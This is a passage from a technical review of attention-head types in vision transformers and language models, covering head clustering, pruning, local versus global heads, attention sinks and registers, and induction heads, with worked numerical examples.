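| Yamamoto and colleagues | Whole CLS attention maps | Faces, whole figures and background |
| Książek and colleagues | Peak CLS attention across images | Two to four groups, mostly by depth |
| *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* | Contribution on each sample | Consistent and sample-specific |

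These groupings can all be correct, because they answer different questions. They also come from different models and layers, so the table can't isolate the effect of the measure. Applying all four measures to the same heads would show how often two heads grouped together under one measure are also grouped together under another.

Assigning each head to a single cluster also hides any variation in how that head behaves across images. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) used an autoencoder to cluster attention patterns from language models and found signs that some heads have several behaviours. For vision transformers, one could report the share of images on which a head falls into each cluster, which would distinguish a head with one stable pattern from a head that switches between two.

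### Pruning without using the clusters

If heads in a cluster do the same job, it should be possible to remove all but one or two of them. Książek and colleagues didn't test this directly, because their pruning method doesn't use the clusters to choose which heads to keep. It gives each head a learned score and gradually turns the scores into a choice of exactly k heads. Meanwhile, it keeps training the network's other parameters so that the output matches the original model's.

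Accuracy on ImageNet depended on how many heads remained:

| Heads kept | ViT-S | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.7% | 84.1% |
| 48 | 79.4% | 82.0% |
| 24 | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| 12 | 71.8% | 77.5% |
| 6 | 68.9% | 73.0% |

ViT-B lost only 3.5 percentage points after 120 of its 144 heads were removed. This is strong evidence that a model can manage with far fewer heads after retraining. But those 120 heads may still have contributed to the original model, because retraining gave the other parameters a chance to adapt.

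In one example, the 24 heads the method kept were spread widely across a plot of head similarity, which may mean that keeping different kinds of heads is useful. A direct test would keep the same number of heads from every cluster and compare the accuracy with that of random selections of the same total size. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether the clusters are useful for pruning.

### Local heads can have distant effects

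Yang and colleagues studied groups of heads in V-JEPA, a video transformer that learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video. Its tokens represent patches at different times. The researchers ranked the model's 384 heads by mean spatial attention distance and kept either the half with the shortest distances or the half with the longest.

They then changed the central token of the input slightly and measured the response elsewhere. The size of the change, ε, was 2% of the length of the token's vector. They applied it in both directions along each of four lines, which gives outputs F₊ and F₋ for each line. The response of a token is

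‖F₊ − F₋‖ / 2ε

averaged over the four lines and the videos, which came from 174 classes of action. To measure distant effects, Yang and colleagues looked at the 52 tokens around the edge of the 14×14 grid at the same moment in the video. At each one, they divided the response with only local heads by the response with only global heads.

In early layers, the global heads produced the larger response, as their attention distances would suggest. The gap gradually narrowed in deeper layers and then reversed. By the last layer, changing the central token affected distant parts of the image and other moments in the video more strongly with the local heads than with the global ones.

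A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each layer of a network has one head, and its output is added to the token it updates. One patch in a 14×14 image changes by 1. If every head copies the patch immediately to the left, the change moves one place to the right per layer. If every head averages all 196 patches, the change reaches the whole image at once, but each patch receives only 1/196 of it. The patch seven places to the right then changes by:

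| Layers | Heads that copy the left-hand patch | Heads that average the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 792 | 20.9 |

The numbers grow because this example has no normalisation. With the copying heads, each number equals the number of ways to choose the seven layers in which the change moves. With the averaging heads, the change after n layers is (2ⁿ − 1)/196. The local heads start with no effect on the distant patch but end with a much larger one than the averaging heads, because they don't dilute the change over the whole image.

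A head with a local attention pattern therefore doesn't necessarily have a local function, because its function also depends on what later layers do with its output. Similarly, a head that attends across the whole image may have little distant influence if it mixes each patch with hundreds of others.

Real heads are more varied than those in the example, so dilution is only one possible explanation for the result in V-JEPA. A head can also respond strongly without being useful to the model. Testing whether a head is useful requires removing it and measuring performance.

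### Removing local heads together

Yang and colleagues removed 96 of V-JEPA's heads, a quarter of the total, and tested how well a linear classifier could identify ten kinds of action. Removing the heads with the highest individual importance lowered accuracy by 34.3 percentage points. Removing those with the shortest spatial distances lowered it by 43.6 points, though many of these heads did not rank highly for importance.

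The importance score averages the loss over random trials, so it may underestimate the importance of heads that can replace one another. Suppose any one of three local heads can do a job, and removing all three causes a loss of 30 points. A random trial that removes 96 of the 384 heads, including one of these three, also removes the other two only about 6% of the time. The average loss attributed to that head for this job is therefore about 1.8 points. Removing all the local heads at once would show the full 30-point loss.

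In two of the three other video models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, removing the most local quarter of heads also damaged action recognition more than removing the most important quarter. In VideoMAE, both removals did about the same damage.

The researchers also tested whether local heads need to adjust their attention to each video. They averaged each head's attention weights over the training videos and over all pairs of tokens with the same displacement in space and time. They then replaced the removed attention with these fixed weights, while still taking the values from the current video. This restored 56% of the accuracy lost by removing the spatially local heads, 75% for the heads with the shortest distances in time, and only 27% for the most important heads.

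Replacing heads' attention weights with a fixed pattern tests a positional label much better than an attention map alone, because it measures how much of the heads' useful effect the pattern can reproduce. With fixed weights in the spatially local heads, accuracy was still about 19 points below the intact model's. Some of that gap probably comes from content-dependent attention, so many of these heads may not be purely positional. But a fixed kernel also removes any differences between the centre of the image and its edges, which could account for part of the loss.

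### What a pattern predicts about a head's effect

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews evidence, mostly from language models, that attention patterns alone cannot establish which parts of an input cause a prediction. In some experiments, researchers changed the patterns greatly without changing the prediction. Yang and colleagues measured how well attention patterns and other properties predict importance in video models.

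They trained a model to predict the importance of unseen heads from up to ten properties, including depth, attention distance, output size and similarity to a fixed kernel. With seven properties, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.28 in V-JEPA and between 0.36 and 0.42 in the other three models, so most of the variation in importance remains unexplained. Heads with shorter spatial distances tended to be more important in all four models.

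Part of the remaining variation depends on how later components use a head's output. In V-JEPA, the size of the immediate change from removing a head was almost unrelated to the head's importance (absolute correlation 0.05). Measured after the same layer's MLP, the change had a correlation of 0.21 with importance. When the researchers kept only the less important half of the heads and retrained just the MLPs, performance partly recovered because the model made better use of the outputs of the unchanged heads.

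A head's attention pattern also doesn't show whether the head helps the model classify an image correctly. In one image from Li and colleagues, the CLS token attended to a person's face in head 9 of the last layer and to a sports jersey in head 10. Both heads would count as content-relevant, but removing head 9 lowered the probability of the correct label, sunglasses, while removing head 10 raised it. Head 9 was misleading in another image, where the correct label was a type of skirt. It attended to a fence in the background, and removing it raised the probability of the correct label.

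Labels are better at predicting how consistent an effect will be across images. Li and colleagues found that when a head was removed, the effect on its own layer varied more between images in later layers, where content-relevant patterns are common. An early offset head probably makes a similar change for every image, and fixed weights may replace much of its function. Predicting whether the final answer will change, and in which direction, also requires knowing what the head copies, how later layers use that information and which other heads can provide it.

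## Head types that language and vision models share

Researchers classified attention heads in language models before the vision transformer existed. The best-known early catalogues date from 2019 and are easy to compare with the vision results because the heads they classify can attend in both directions, like those in a ViT. Two of the catalogues cover BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words, much as BEiT learns by predicting hidden patches. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, the same as ViT-B.

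### The language catalogues

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark et al. (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia segments. Four heads gave, on average, more than half of their attention to the previous token (a word or part of a word), and five gave more than half to the next one. Other heads spread their attention broadly, followed grammatical relations, or attended mainly to the separator, a special token that marks the end of each passage.

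Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models with 48 heads in the part that reads the source sentence. They set explicit criteria for three types:

- A *positional* head gives its largest weight to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this was always an adjacent token.
- A *syntactic* head finds a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object, at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always picks the most common relative position.
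- A *rare-word* head points to the least frequent words in the sentence.

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) sorts BERT's attention matrices into five classes by shape. Vertical lines appear when many tokens attend to the same token, and diagonal lines appear when tokens attend to the one before or after. A third class combines the two. Blocks appear when tokens attend within their own sentence, and a heterogeneous class covers everything else. The researchers labelled about 400 matrices by hand and trained a convolutional network to label many more. Between 32% and 61% were heterogeneous, depending on the task.

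The criteria can give different results for the same head. A head that always gives 30% of its attention to the previous token and less to every other token is positional by Voita and colleagues' criterion, but it falls below the 50% that Clark and colleagues reported. A head that gives the previous token 90% of its attention in 85% of cases, and none in the rest, averages 77%. That is above 50%, but the head is not positional by Voita and colleagues' criterion.

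A newer catalogue suggests that pure types are uncommon. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) covers all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a language model with a causal mask, and divides each head's attention among 12 operations, such as attending to the current token, the previous one, or those 9 to 16 places back. With attention sinks left out, the median head's most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of its attention. Most heads are therefore mixtures, like many vision heads.

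### Three strengths of match

A language head and a vision head can match in three ways. The weakest match is having attention maps of the same shape. A similar query–key mechanism is a stronger match, because the two heads then produce their maps in the same way. The strongest is a similar effect when removed, because it shows that the models depend on the heads in a comparable way. A pair of heads can match in one of these ways without matching in the others.

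| Language type | Vision type | Strength of match | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous- and next-token heads | Offset heads | Similar picture, plausibly a similar mechanism | Joint query–key plots of both (Yeh and colleagues), average attention in each (Clark and colleagues, Walmer and colleagues) |
| Same-token heads | Self-attending and similar-patch heads | Partly similar picture and mechanism | Overlapping queries and keys in BERT and ViT-32 (Yeh and colleagues) |
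| Broad heads in lower layers | Global heads in the first layers | Similar picture | Entropy in BERT, attention distance in ViTs |
| Blocks within a sentence | Blocks within an image region | Similar picture, probably different causes | Shapes of attention matrices |
| Sinks on the first token or separators | Sinks on the CLS token, patches or registers | Similar picture and effect, partly similar mechanism | Changes to sink attention in both kinds of model |

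### Neighbouring words and neighbouring patches

Yeh and colleagues made the most direct comparison by applying their joint plots of queries and keys to BERT and GPT-2 as well as to vision transformers. They used 200 sentences from each text dataset. The plots for several BERT heads showed spirals or small clumps. In layer 3, head 9, the spiral followed the order of the words, and each token attended to the next one. They had used the same tool to find the heads in ViT-32 that attend to the patch on the left, right, above or below.

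Nearby points in the plots are good evidence of attention in BERT but weaker evidence in GPT-2. The average correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 in BERT and −0.792 in GPT-2, with the vision transformers in between.

The attention matrices of the two types also look alike. A head that attends to the patch on the left produces a line just below the main diagonal, as a previous-token head does, except that the line has a gap wherever a new row of patches begins. A head that attends to the patch above would correspond to a text head that attends 14 tokens back, but Yeh and colleagues saw no offsets greater than two or three. Heads that attend to the patch above or below therefore match previous-token heads only in that both attend to a neighbour.

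Studies also use the word "diagonal" differently. *The geometry of BERT* (2025) separates the main diagonal, where tokens attend to themselves, from the lines above and below it. Kovaleva and colleagues used "diagonal" for attention to the previous or next token, and Li and colleagues used it in vision for both a token's attention to itself and attention at any fixed displacement. The share of diagonal heads in one study therefore can't be compared directly with the share in another.

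Image edges create a similar problem for the 90% criterion. On a 14×14 grid, 14 patches have no left-hand neighbour, so even a perfect offset head can attend to the left for at most 92.9% of patches. On the 7×7 grid of ViT-32 the limit is 85.7%, so no offset head could qualify. Applying the language criterion to images would mean leaving out patches whose target lies outside the grid.

The two types of head plausibly share a mechanism. BERT and the original ViT both add a learned position embedding to each token before the first layer, so the same kind of rotation between positions could produce attention to the previous word or to the patch on the left. But the plots show only that queries lie near the keys of their neighbours. Running the shuffling test suggested earlier for offset heads on words too would show whether both types of head depend on position.

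The depth of these heads may depend more on how a model is trained than on the kind of input. In BERT, the previous-token heads were in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, and the next-token heads were in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6. MAE and BEiT, the vision models whose offset heads continue into deeper layers, learn by filling in hidden content, as BERT does. The parallel is loose because it involves few models and the studies identified the heads differently.

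The evidence from removing heads is harder to compare. Voita and colleagues pruned a translation model while continuing to train its encoder. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches reference translations, by 0.15. In another model, positional, syntactic and rare-word heads all remained when 17 heads were left. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) likewise reports that many of the heads that consistently survived pruning had diagonal patterns.

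In vision, Li and colleagues removed one offset head and barely changed the prediction. Yang and colleagues badly damaged a video model by removing the most local quarter of its heads, but local heads aren't necessarily offset heads. Pruning with further training also differs from removal because the remaining heads can change. As Voita and colleagues pruned more heads, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations too. Książek and colleagues also retrained their vision transformers during pruning, so classifying the surviving heads would allow a fairer comparison with Voita and colleagues' results. For now, previous-token and offset heads have similar attention patterns and perhaps similar mechanisms, but no one has shown that they have similar effects.

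### The same word and a similar patch

Yeh and colleagues found that queries and keys overlapped almost completely in the plots of some BERT heads. Tokens in these heads typically attended to themselves and to other occurrences of the same token. One such head in layer 2 also placed words with related meanings close together.

The self-attending head in ViT-32 has the same geometry, since each patch's query lies almost on top of its own key. Its query and key matrices are also nearly the same. Yeh and colleagues didn't report whether this is true for BERT, so the evidence for a shared mechanism is stronger on the vision side.

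The attention patterns match less well. The ViT-32 head attends only to the current patch, while the BERT heads also attend to repetitions elsewhere in the sentence. Repeated words can show whether a head uses position or content. If "the" in position 3 attends to "the" in position 9, the head can't be using position alone. Exact repeats are rare among patches of a photograph, so a self-attending vision head could be using either. The vision heads that match hue or brightness are probably closer counterparts to BERT's same-token heads, because they also connect similar content across a distance.

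Heads that attend only to the current token seem unusual in BERT, where Clark and colleagues found that most heads gave it little weight. None of the three 2019 catalogues has a category for same-token heads, so the effect of removing them is unknown in these studies. Li and colleagues removed a self-attending head from the first layer of a vision transformer and found that it mattered a great deal to the prediction, but this result covers only one head in one model.

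### Broad attention and blocks

Language and vision models both have heads in their early layers that average over most of the input. In BERT's lower layers, Clark and colleagues found heads that rarely gave more than 10% of their attention to any one word, so their output was roughly an average over the text. These heads resemble the global heads in the first layers of vision transformers, including those that Li and colleagues found to attend evenly at every distance.

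In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and Li (2020) also grouped BERT's heads by attention distance. That measure needs a different baseline in text. A head that attends evenly to a long sentence has a mean distance of about a third of the sentence's length, compared with 0.52 of the width of a square image. With a cutoff of 0.4, the same even attention would count as local in text and global in an image.

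Broad heads in vision models and BERT have similar attention maps, but they have not been shown to serve the same function. Walmer and colleagues suggest that some early vision heads collect a low-resolution copy of the image, which has no obvious equivalent in the BERT results. Neither group removed the heads to see what depended on them.

Blocks are a weaker case of a shared head type, because the attention matrices show the same pattern but the heads need different information to produce it. A block in BERT usually covers one of two sentences, and the separator marks where each sentence ends. A block in a vision transformer covers patches in the same region, whose boundaries depend on what the image shows.

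Even in BERT, the shape of a head's attention pattern can be misleading about where its information comes from. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) traces each head's output back to the original input words. By this measure, heads with vertical or diagonal patterns behaved much like heterogeneous ones, because the tokens they attend to already contained information from other tokens. Block patterns remained visible only up to layer 4. The same caution applies to offset heads in the later layers of MAE and BEiT, where the patch on the left may contain information from much of the image.

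### Why language heads have sinks

The vertical lines that Kovaleva and colleagues described come almost entirely from attention to the CLS token and the separators. Clark and colleagues found that separators received over half of all attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10. Evenly spread attention would give the two separators in a 128-token segment 1/64 of the total, or about 1.6%.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to a separator works as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. In one head of layer 8, for example, objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. They doubted that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other tokens to read, because separators gave more than 90% of their own attention to themselves and each other, leaving little for the rest of the passage.

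A head needs such a target because softmax makes its attention weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. For example, suppose a head is meant to attend to one matching token among 196, and every token that doesn't match scores 0. When there is no match, each token receives 1/196 of the attention, and the head outputs an average of 196 unrelated values. Now add a sink that always scores 8 and has a value of zero. The sink takes 94% of the attention, so the unwanted output shrinks to 6% of its former size. If a match then appears with a score of 12, it receives 98% of the attention, so the sink barely weakens the output when there is a match.

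Clark and colleagues tested whether attention to separator tokens acts as a no-op by measuring how strongly small changes in each attention weight would affect BERT's training loss. From layer 5, where attention to separators becomes high, changes in that attention had very little effect. This is consistent with a no-op, but a test of small changes doesn't show what would happen if the attention sink were removed.

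*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* describes an experiment on attention sinks in Mistral-7B. In the layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens damaged predictions more than deleting the head. Sink attention has to go to a token where it does no harm, and ordinary tokens don't meet that requirement.

GPT-2 has no separator between passages in these tests, so its heads use the first token as a sink instead. Yeh and colleagues found that many heads gave it most of their attention, especially in later layers. In a model with a causal mask, the first token works well as a sink because every later token can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't change with the rest of the text. When the researchers hid the first token and rescaled the remaining weights, other patterns became visible. But if the first token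 takes 95% of a head's attention, those patterns describe only the other 5%.

Counting only attention that can affect the output also makes sinks less prominent. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) removes the part of BERT's attention weights that the value vectors cancel out. Fewer heads then have vertical patterns, and more have block or diagonal ones.

### Sparse repeating patterns and high-norm tokens

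The vision counterpart is the pattern described earlier, in which heads attend to a few arbitrary patches. It appears from the middle layers on in models trained with labels or CLIP. Walmer and colleagues called these attention maps sparse repeating patterns, because the same arrangement recurs across heads and layers. They suggested that scene analysis was complete by these layers, which were computing the final decision. The features kept improving in the same layers, so the patterns did not mean that useful processing had stopped.

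Darcet and colleagues (2023) gave a more specific account, which *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) summarises. They found that some patch tokens in large models develop much longer vectors than the rest. These high-norm tokens usually lie in uniform areas such as plain background and attract strong attention from the CLS token. They also lose information about their own patch. In two of the tests, which *Beyond Semantics* (2026) describes, it was hard to recover a high-norm token's position or pixels from the token, but easy to classify the whole image from it.

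Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image, so they added register tokens during training to hold that information instead. The high norms moved to the registers, and the attention maps over the patches became much cleaner.

The location of a sink doesn't always depend on the image. Sparse repeating patterns remain visible after averaging over 5,000 images, which suggests that sinks favour particular places on the grid. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that they tend to lie near image edges. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a robotics project, traces sinks in SigLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to a few unusual position embeddings. One had a length of 313, compared with an average of 22, and attracted attention regardless of what the patch showed. A head attending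 to that cell would look positional, but the position carries no useful information about the scene.

Identifying high-norm tokens also requires a suitable threshold. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as the longest 2% of token vectors in each model, so every model has outliers, even one whose token vectors are all of similar length. A gap in length between a few very long vectors and the rest is better evidence of outliers.

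### What produces the high norms

Jiang and colleagues traced the high norms in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of layer 6. In averages over 1,000 images, the high norms appeared after that MLP, and strong attention from the CLS token followed. The neurons, which the researchers called register neurons, were consistently very active at the affected patches.

To test whether these neurons cause the sinks, the researchers took each neuron's highest activation in an image, copied it to a randomly chosen patch, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the CLS attention moved to the chosen patch. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect. They could also arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart.

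They then moved the activation to an extra token outside the image, which the model had never seen in training. The patches lost their high norms, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. Setting the neurons to zero without moving their activation elsewhere lowered accuracy by about 20%. The model therefore needs a high-norm token, but that token doesn't have to be an image patch.

*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) also supports this. When the original high-norm tokens are removed, other suitable tokens take over their role. Similarly, in language models that generate text by gradually filling in hidden tokens, the sinks tend to move as more of the text appears, according to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026).

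Starting weights also affect the tendency to form sinks. *Procedural Core* (2026) tests a way of initialising a vision transformer that leads to fewer high-norm tokens after training. At their peak, these tokens received 17.7% of all attention, compared with 50.4% with ordinary initialisation. Shuffling the initialisation's query and key weights preserved the benefit, but shuffling its value and output weights removed most of it. The tendency to form sinks therefore depends partly on what heads copy, even though a sink is visible only in where they attend.

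### Sinks that suppress and sinks that broadcast

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that vision transformers have both sinks with nothing to read and sinks that store information, although the two explanations seem to conflict. The first kind, a no-op sink, adds almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it, while the second, a broadcast sink, adds nearly the same substantial vector to all of them.

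The attention maps can be identical, but the values can't. Suppose every token gives at least 1 − ε of its attention to the sink, the head's output has a length of at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. The sink's value vector v then satisfies

‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

A no-op sink must have a very short value vector. Suppose a head puts 98% of its attention on the sink, its output has length at most 0.1, and the other value vectors have length at most 5. The other tokens then contribute at most 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 to the output, so the sink's value vector can have length at most (0.1 + 0.1)/0.98, or about 0.2.

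A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and the head's updates to different tokens are all nearly multiples of that vector, so the matrix of updates is close to rank 1.

In DINOv2-Giant, the largest DINOv2 model, the sinks formed two clusters. Sinks in early to middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as expected of no-op sinks. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a rank close to 1. Sinks were also concentrated in certain heads: in DINOv2-Large, some heads had a sink in nearly 80% of images, while neighboring heads never had one. "Sink head" is therefore a reasonable category, but it covers two functions.

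Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the final patch tokens:

| Change | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use the sink's value from another image | Little effect | Fairly small effect |
| Use the value of an ordinary token | Larger effect | Large effect |
| Remove the attention to the sink | Larger effect | Large effect |

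The second row is evidence against the idea that broadcast sinks distribute information about the image. If a value from another image works almost as well, most of what the sink adds is the same for every image. High-norm tokens do hold information about the whole image. Jiang and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs with 84.5% accuracy from one such token in DINOv2, compared with 73.3% from a central patch. But a head's value matrix can discard most of a token's content, so the head doesn't necessarily pass on the information stored in a sink.

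In the version of DINOv2-Giant with registers, the registers absorb most of the sink attention, but both kinds of sink remain.

Another approach is gating, which lets a head reduce its output directly. In a ViT-L that Fesser and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, gating lowered the number of no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero. This is good evidence that heads use these sinks because they have no other way to reduce their output. But broadcast sinks, the model's other use for sinks, rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

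### How closely the sinks match

No-op sinks are the best-supported match in the table. In both Mistral-7B and DINOv2, attention to a sink is harmless, but redirecting that attention to ordinary tokens does damage. The sizes of the effects can't be compared, because the Mistral-7B experiment measured prediction quality and the DINOv2 experiment measured changes in patch tokens. The direction is the same, though, and the softmax explanation applies equally to words and patches.

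The tokens that act as sinks also change across layers in a similar order. BERT's heads attend to the CLS token in early layers, to separators in middle layers and to full stops and commas near the end. In DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the main sinks are the CLS token in early layers and patches in later ones. Full stops, commas and plain background patches all have little content of their own.

The query–key mechanism behind sinks is only partly the same in language and vision models. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier work also traced sinks in language models to neurons with very high activations. However, GPT-2's queries were on average 4.59 units shorter than its keys, an unexplained difference, while BERT's were 0.41 units longer. Yeh and colleagues didn't establish whether this difference helps to create GPT-2's sinks. GPT-2's causal mask also makes the first token an obvious place for a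 sink, whereas in a vision transformer something else must determine which token, a patch or CLS, becomes one.

The language results above don't demonstrate a counterpart to broadcast sinks. Clark and colleagues considered whether BERT's separators play a similar role and found evidence against it. Testing BERT and GPT-2 with the four changes from the table of interventions would show whether either model has broadcast sinks.

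### How sinks distort other measures

A sink can change a head's category without changing what the head does for the image. Suppose a local head has a mean attention distance of 0.10 image widths when it has something to read, but gives 60% of its attention to a no-op sink in one corner. The average distance to a corner is 0.77, so the measured distance becomes

0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.77 = 0.50

which is almost the same as for uniform attention. If the sink were a register, and the code didn't rescale the remaining weights, the result would be 0.04. The same head could look global in a model without registers and extremely local in a model with them.

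Measures of object overlap can fail more abruptly. Suppose the CLS token gives 65% of its attention to one background patch and spreads the rest evenly over an object that covers 49 patches. A mask that keeps 60% of the attention contains only the background patch, so its IoU with the object is 0. Leaving out this sink patch and rescaling the remaining attention would give a mask of 30 object patches, with an IoU of 0.61. This is probably why Walmer and colleagues saw object overlap fall in the label-trained and CLIP models where the sparse repeating patterns begin.

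The results from real models are more mixed. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms out of the image, the mean IoU of OpenCLIP's average CLS attention maps rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. DINOv2's rose only from 38.3% to 38.9%, and a separately trained DINOv2 with registers scored 33.9%, although it labelled more pixels correctly. Nozawa and colleagues used a different threshold on the same images and found slightly higher IoU with registers. Removing sinks can make attention maps more accurate, but the size and direction of the change depend on how researchers turn the maps into masks.

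The gain was much larger for a method that finds objects from a model's internal features. On PASCAL VOC 2012, moving DINOv2's high norms to an extra token raised the share of correctly located objects from 36.8% to 57.9%. The same change left OpenCLIP at 35.9%. A model's sinks can therefore spoil its attention maps more than its features.

Sinks could also affect groupings that don't measure distance or overlap. The clusters that Książek and colleagues found depend on the largest weight the CLS token gives to any patch. If that patch is a sink, two heads may fall into the same cluster because they are inactive on the same images.

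One remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector that it copies. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* reports that a correction of this kind reduced attention to special tokens and revealed more diagonal patterns. If the sink's value vector in the example above is a tenth as long as the others, the sink's share falls from 60% to 13%. The head's mean distance then falls from 0.50 to 0.19, below the 0.26 cutoff, so the head counts as local. A broadcast sink would keep its share because its value vector is as long as any other, and the head would still count as global.

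## Head types specific to text or to images

Previous-token heads, same-token heads and attention sinks all have counterparts in vision transformers. The induction head, probably the most closely studied head in language models, has no established counterpart. Some vision heads attend along a column or separate a figure from its background, and no catalogue of language heads includes either type.

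### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If A was followed by B before, and the current token is A again, the head makes B a more likely prediction. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described this as the work of two heads in different layers. For the sequence "A B C A", the steps are:

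1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the token after it. B's vector now records that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head turns the last A into a query that matches any token preceded by an A.
3. B's key contains that record, so the head attends to B.
4. The head copies B's identity into the last position, which raises the score of B as the next token.

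Suppose a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0:

| Token read | Token before it | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | None | 0 | 0.007 |
| B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| Last A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

Without the previous-token head, all four scores would be 0 and B would receive a quarter of the attention.

The algebra shows why the trick works for any A and B. Write a and b for the original token vectors and Φ for the previous-token head's combined value and output matrices. After the first head, B's vector is b + Φa, a form that *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) also uses. Leaving aside what the last A received from C, its score with B is

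aᵀM(b + Φa) = aᵀMb + aᵀMΦa

where M is the induction head's query-key matrix. If M has learned to undo Φ, the last term is large whenever the same token appears on both sides. One layer isn't enough, because B and the second A start with no information in common, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. *Talking Heads* (2024) gives an example from GPT-2, where previous-token head 11 in layer 4 feeds induction head 5 in layer 5.

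Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the attended token's score. The tokens are random so that the model can't rely on phrases it saw in training.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads greatly reduced this improvement. For large models, their main evidence was that induction heads and in-context learning develop at the same time during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate and are a rival explanation for in-context learning.

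The number of induction heads is also a poor guide to how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13–15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, but only four in similar models with a separate copying component. The models with fewer induction heads were better at copying random sequences. A vision model without induction heads might therefore still copy repeated content some other way.

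### Looking for induction heads in images

In a hypothetical visual version, a BEiT-style model has to fill in a hidden patch on a tiled floor. The patch to its left shows tile A, and elsewhere in the image tile A has tile B on its right. An offset head that attends to the left could copy A's features into both B and the hidden patch. A later head could match those two copies and bring B's features into the hidden patch.

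Vision transformers have both offset heads and heads that match similar content. But a search of the preprint server arXiv found no test of whether these heads combine in this way among image patches, in image models, video models or models that generate images step by step.

Such circuits may be rarer in images for several reasons. Most vision transformers aren't trained to predict a neighbouring patch, so copying one helps them little. A patch also has several neighbours, and each direction would need its own offset head. Photographs seldom repeat a patch exactly, whereas text often repeats words. The lack of a causal mask is probably not a reason, since the tiled-floor circuit works without one.

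Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about exact repetition in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*. They trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on sequences of eight image–label pairs followed by a ninth image, whose label the model had to predict. In 90% of the sequences, the context contained useful examples. These were three other images from the ninth image's class in one version, and three copies of the ninth image itself in another.

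An induction circuit needs two parts, and neither is useful alone. The label has to record which image came before it, and a later head has to find the image most like the new one. When the new image is an exact copy of an earlier one, the second part is almost trivial, which makes the first part useful to learn.

The results fit this account. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, a clear previous-token head appeared in layer 1 only when training included exact copies. In layer 2, the new image then attended to the labels of the images most similar to it. One exact copy in the context was enough to produce in-context learning on Omniglot, while training with similar but not identical characters produced a weaker form that tended to fade. On each of three harder datasets of photographs and textures, only training with exact copies produced in-context learning.

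This is good evidence that repetition helps induction heads form and that they can handle visual input, but not evidence about patches. Each token in the experiment was a whole image or a label, the model had a causal mask, and every label came straight after its image, so the sequence closely resembled "A B … A".

Models that generate images in sequence would be natural to study next. Early ones produced tokens row by row, much as people read text. Newer ones, called visual autoregressive (VAR) models, first generate a coarse version of the whole image and then finer ones. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) calls the interpretability of VAR models "largely underexplored".

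Researchers have reported different head types in VAR models. *Head-Aware KV Cache Compression for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2025) divides the heads into contextual and structural ones, and finds that each head keeps its type across inputs and scales. According to its successor, *HACK++* (2026), contextual heads mainly keep the image's meaning consistent, while structural heads mainly keep its spatial layout consistent. Images remained good when the researchers compressed the contextual heads' stored keys and values by 90%, but degraded badly when they compressed those of the structural heads by more than 50%. These results show that the two types behave differently, but don't test whether any head matches an earlier pattern and copies what came next.

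### Syntactic and name-mover heads

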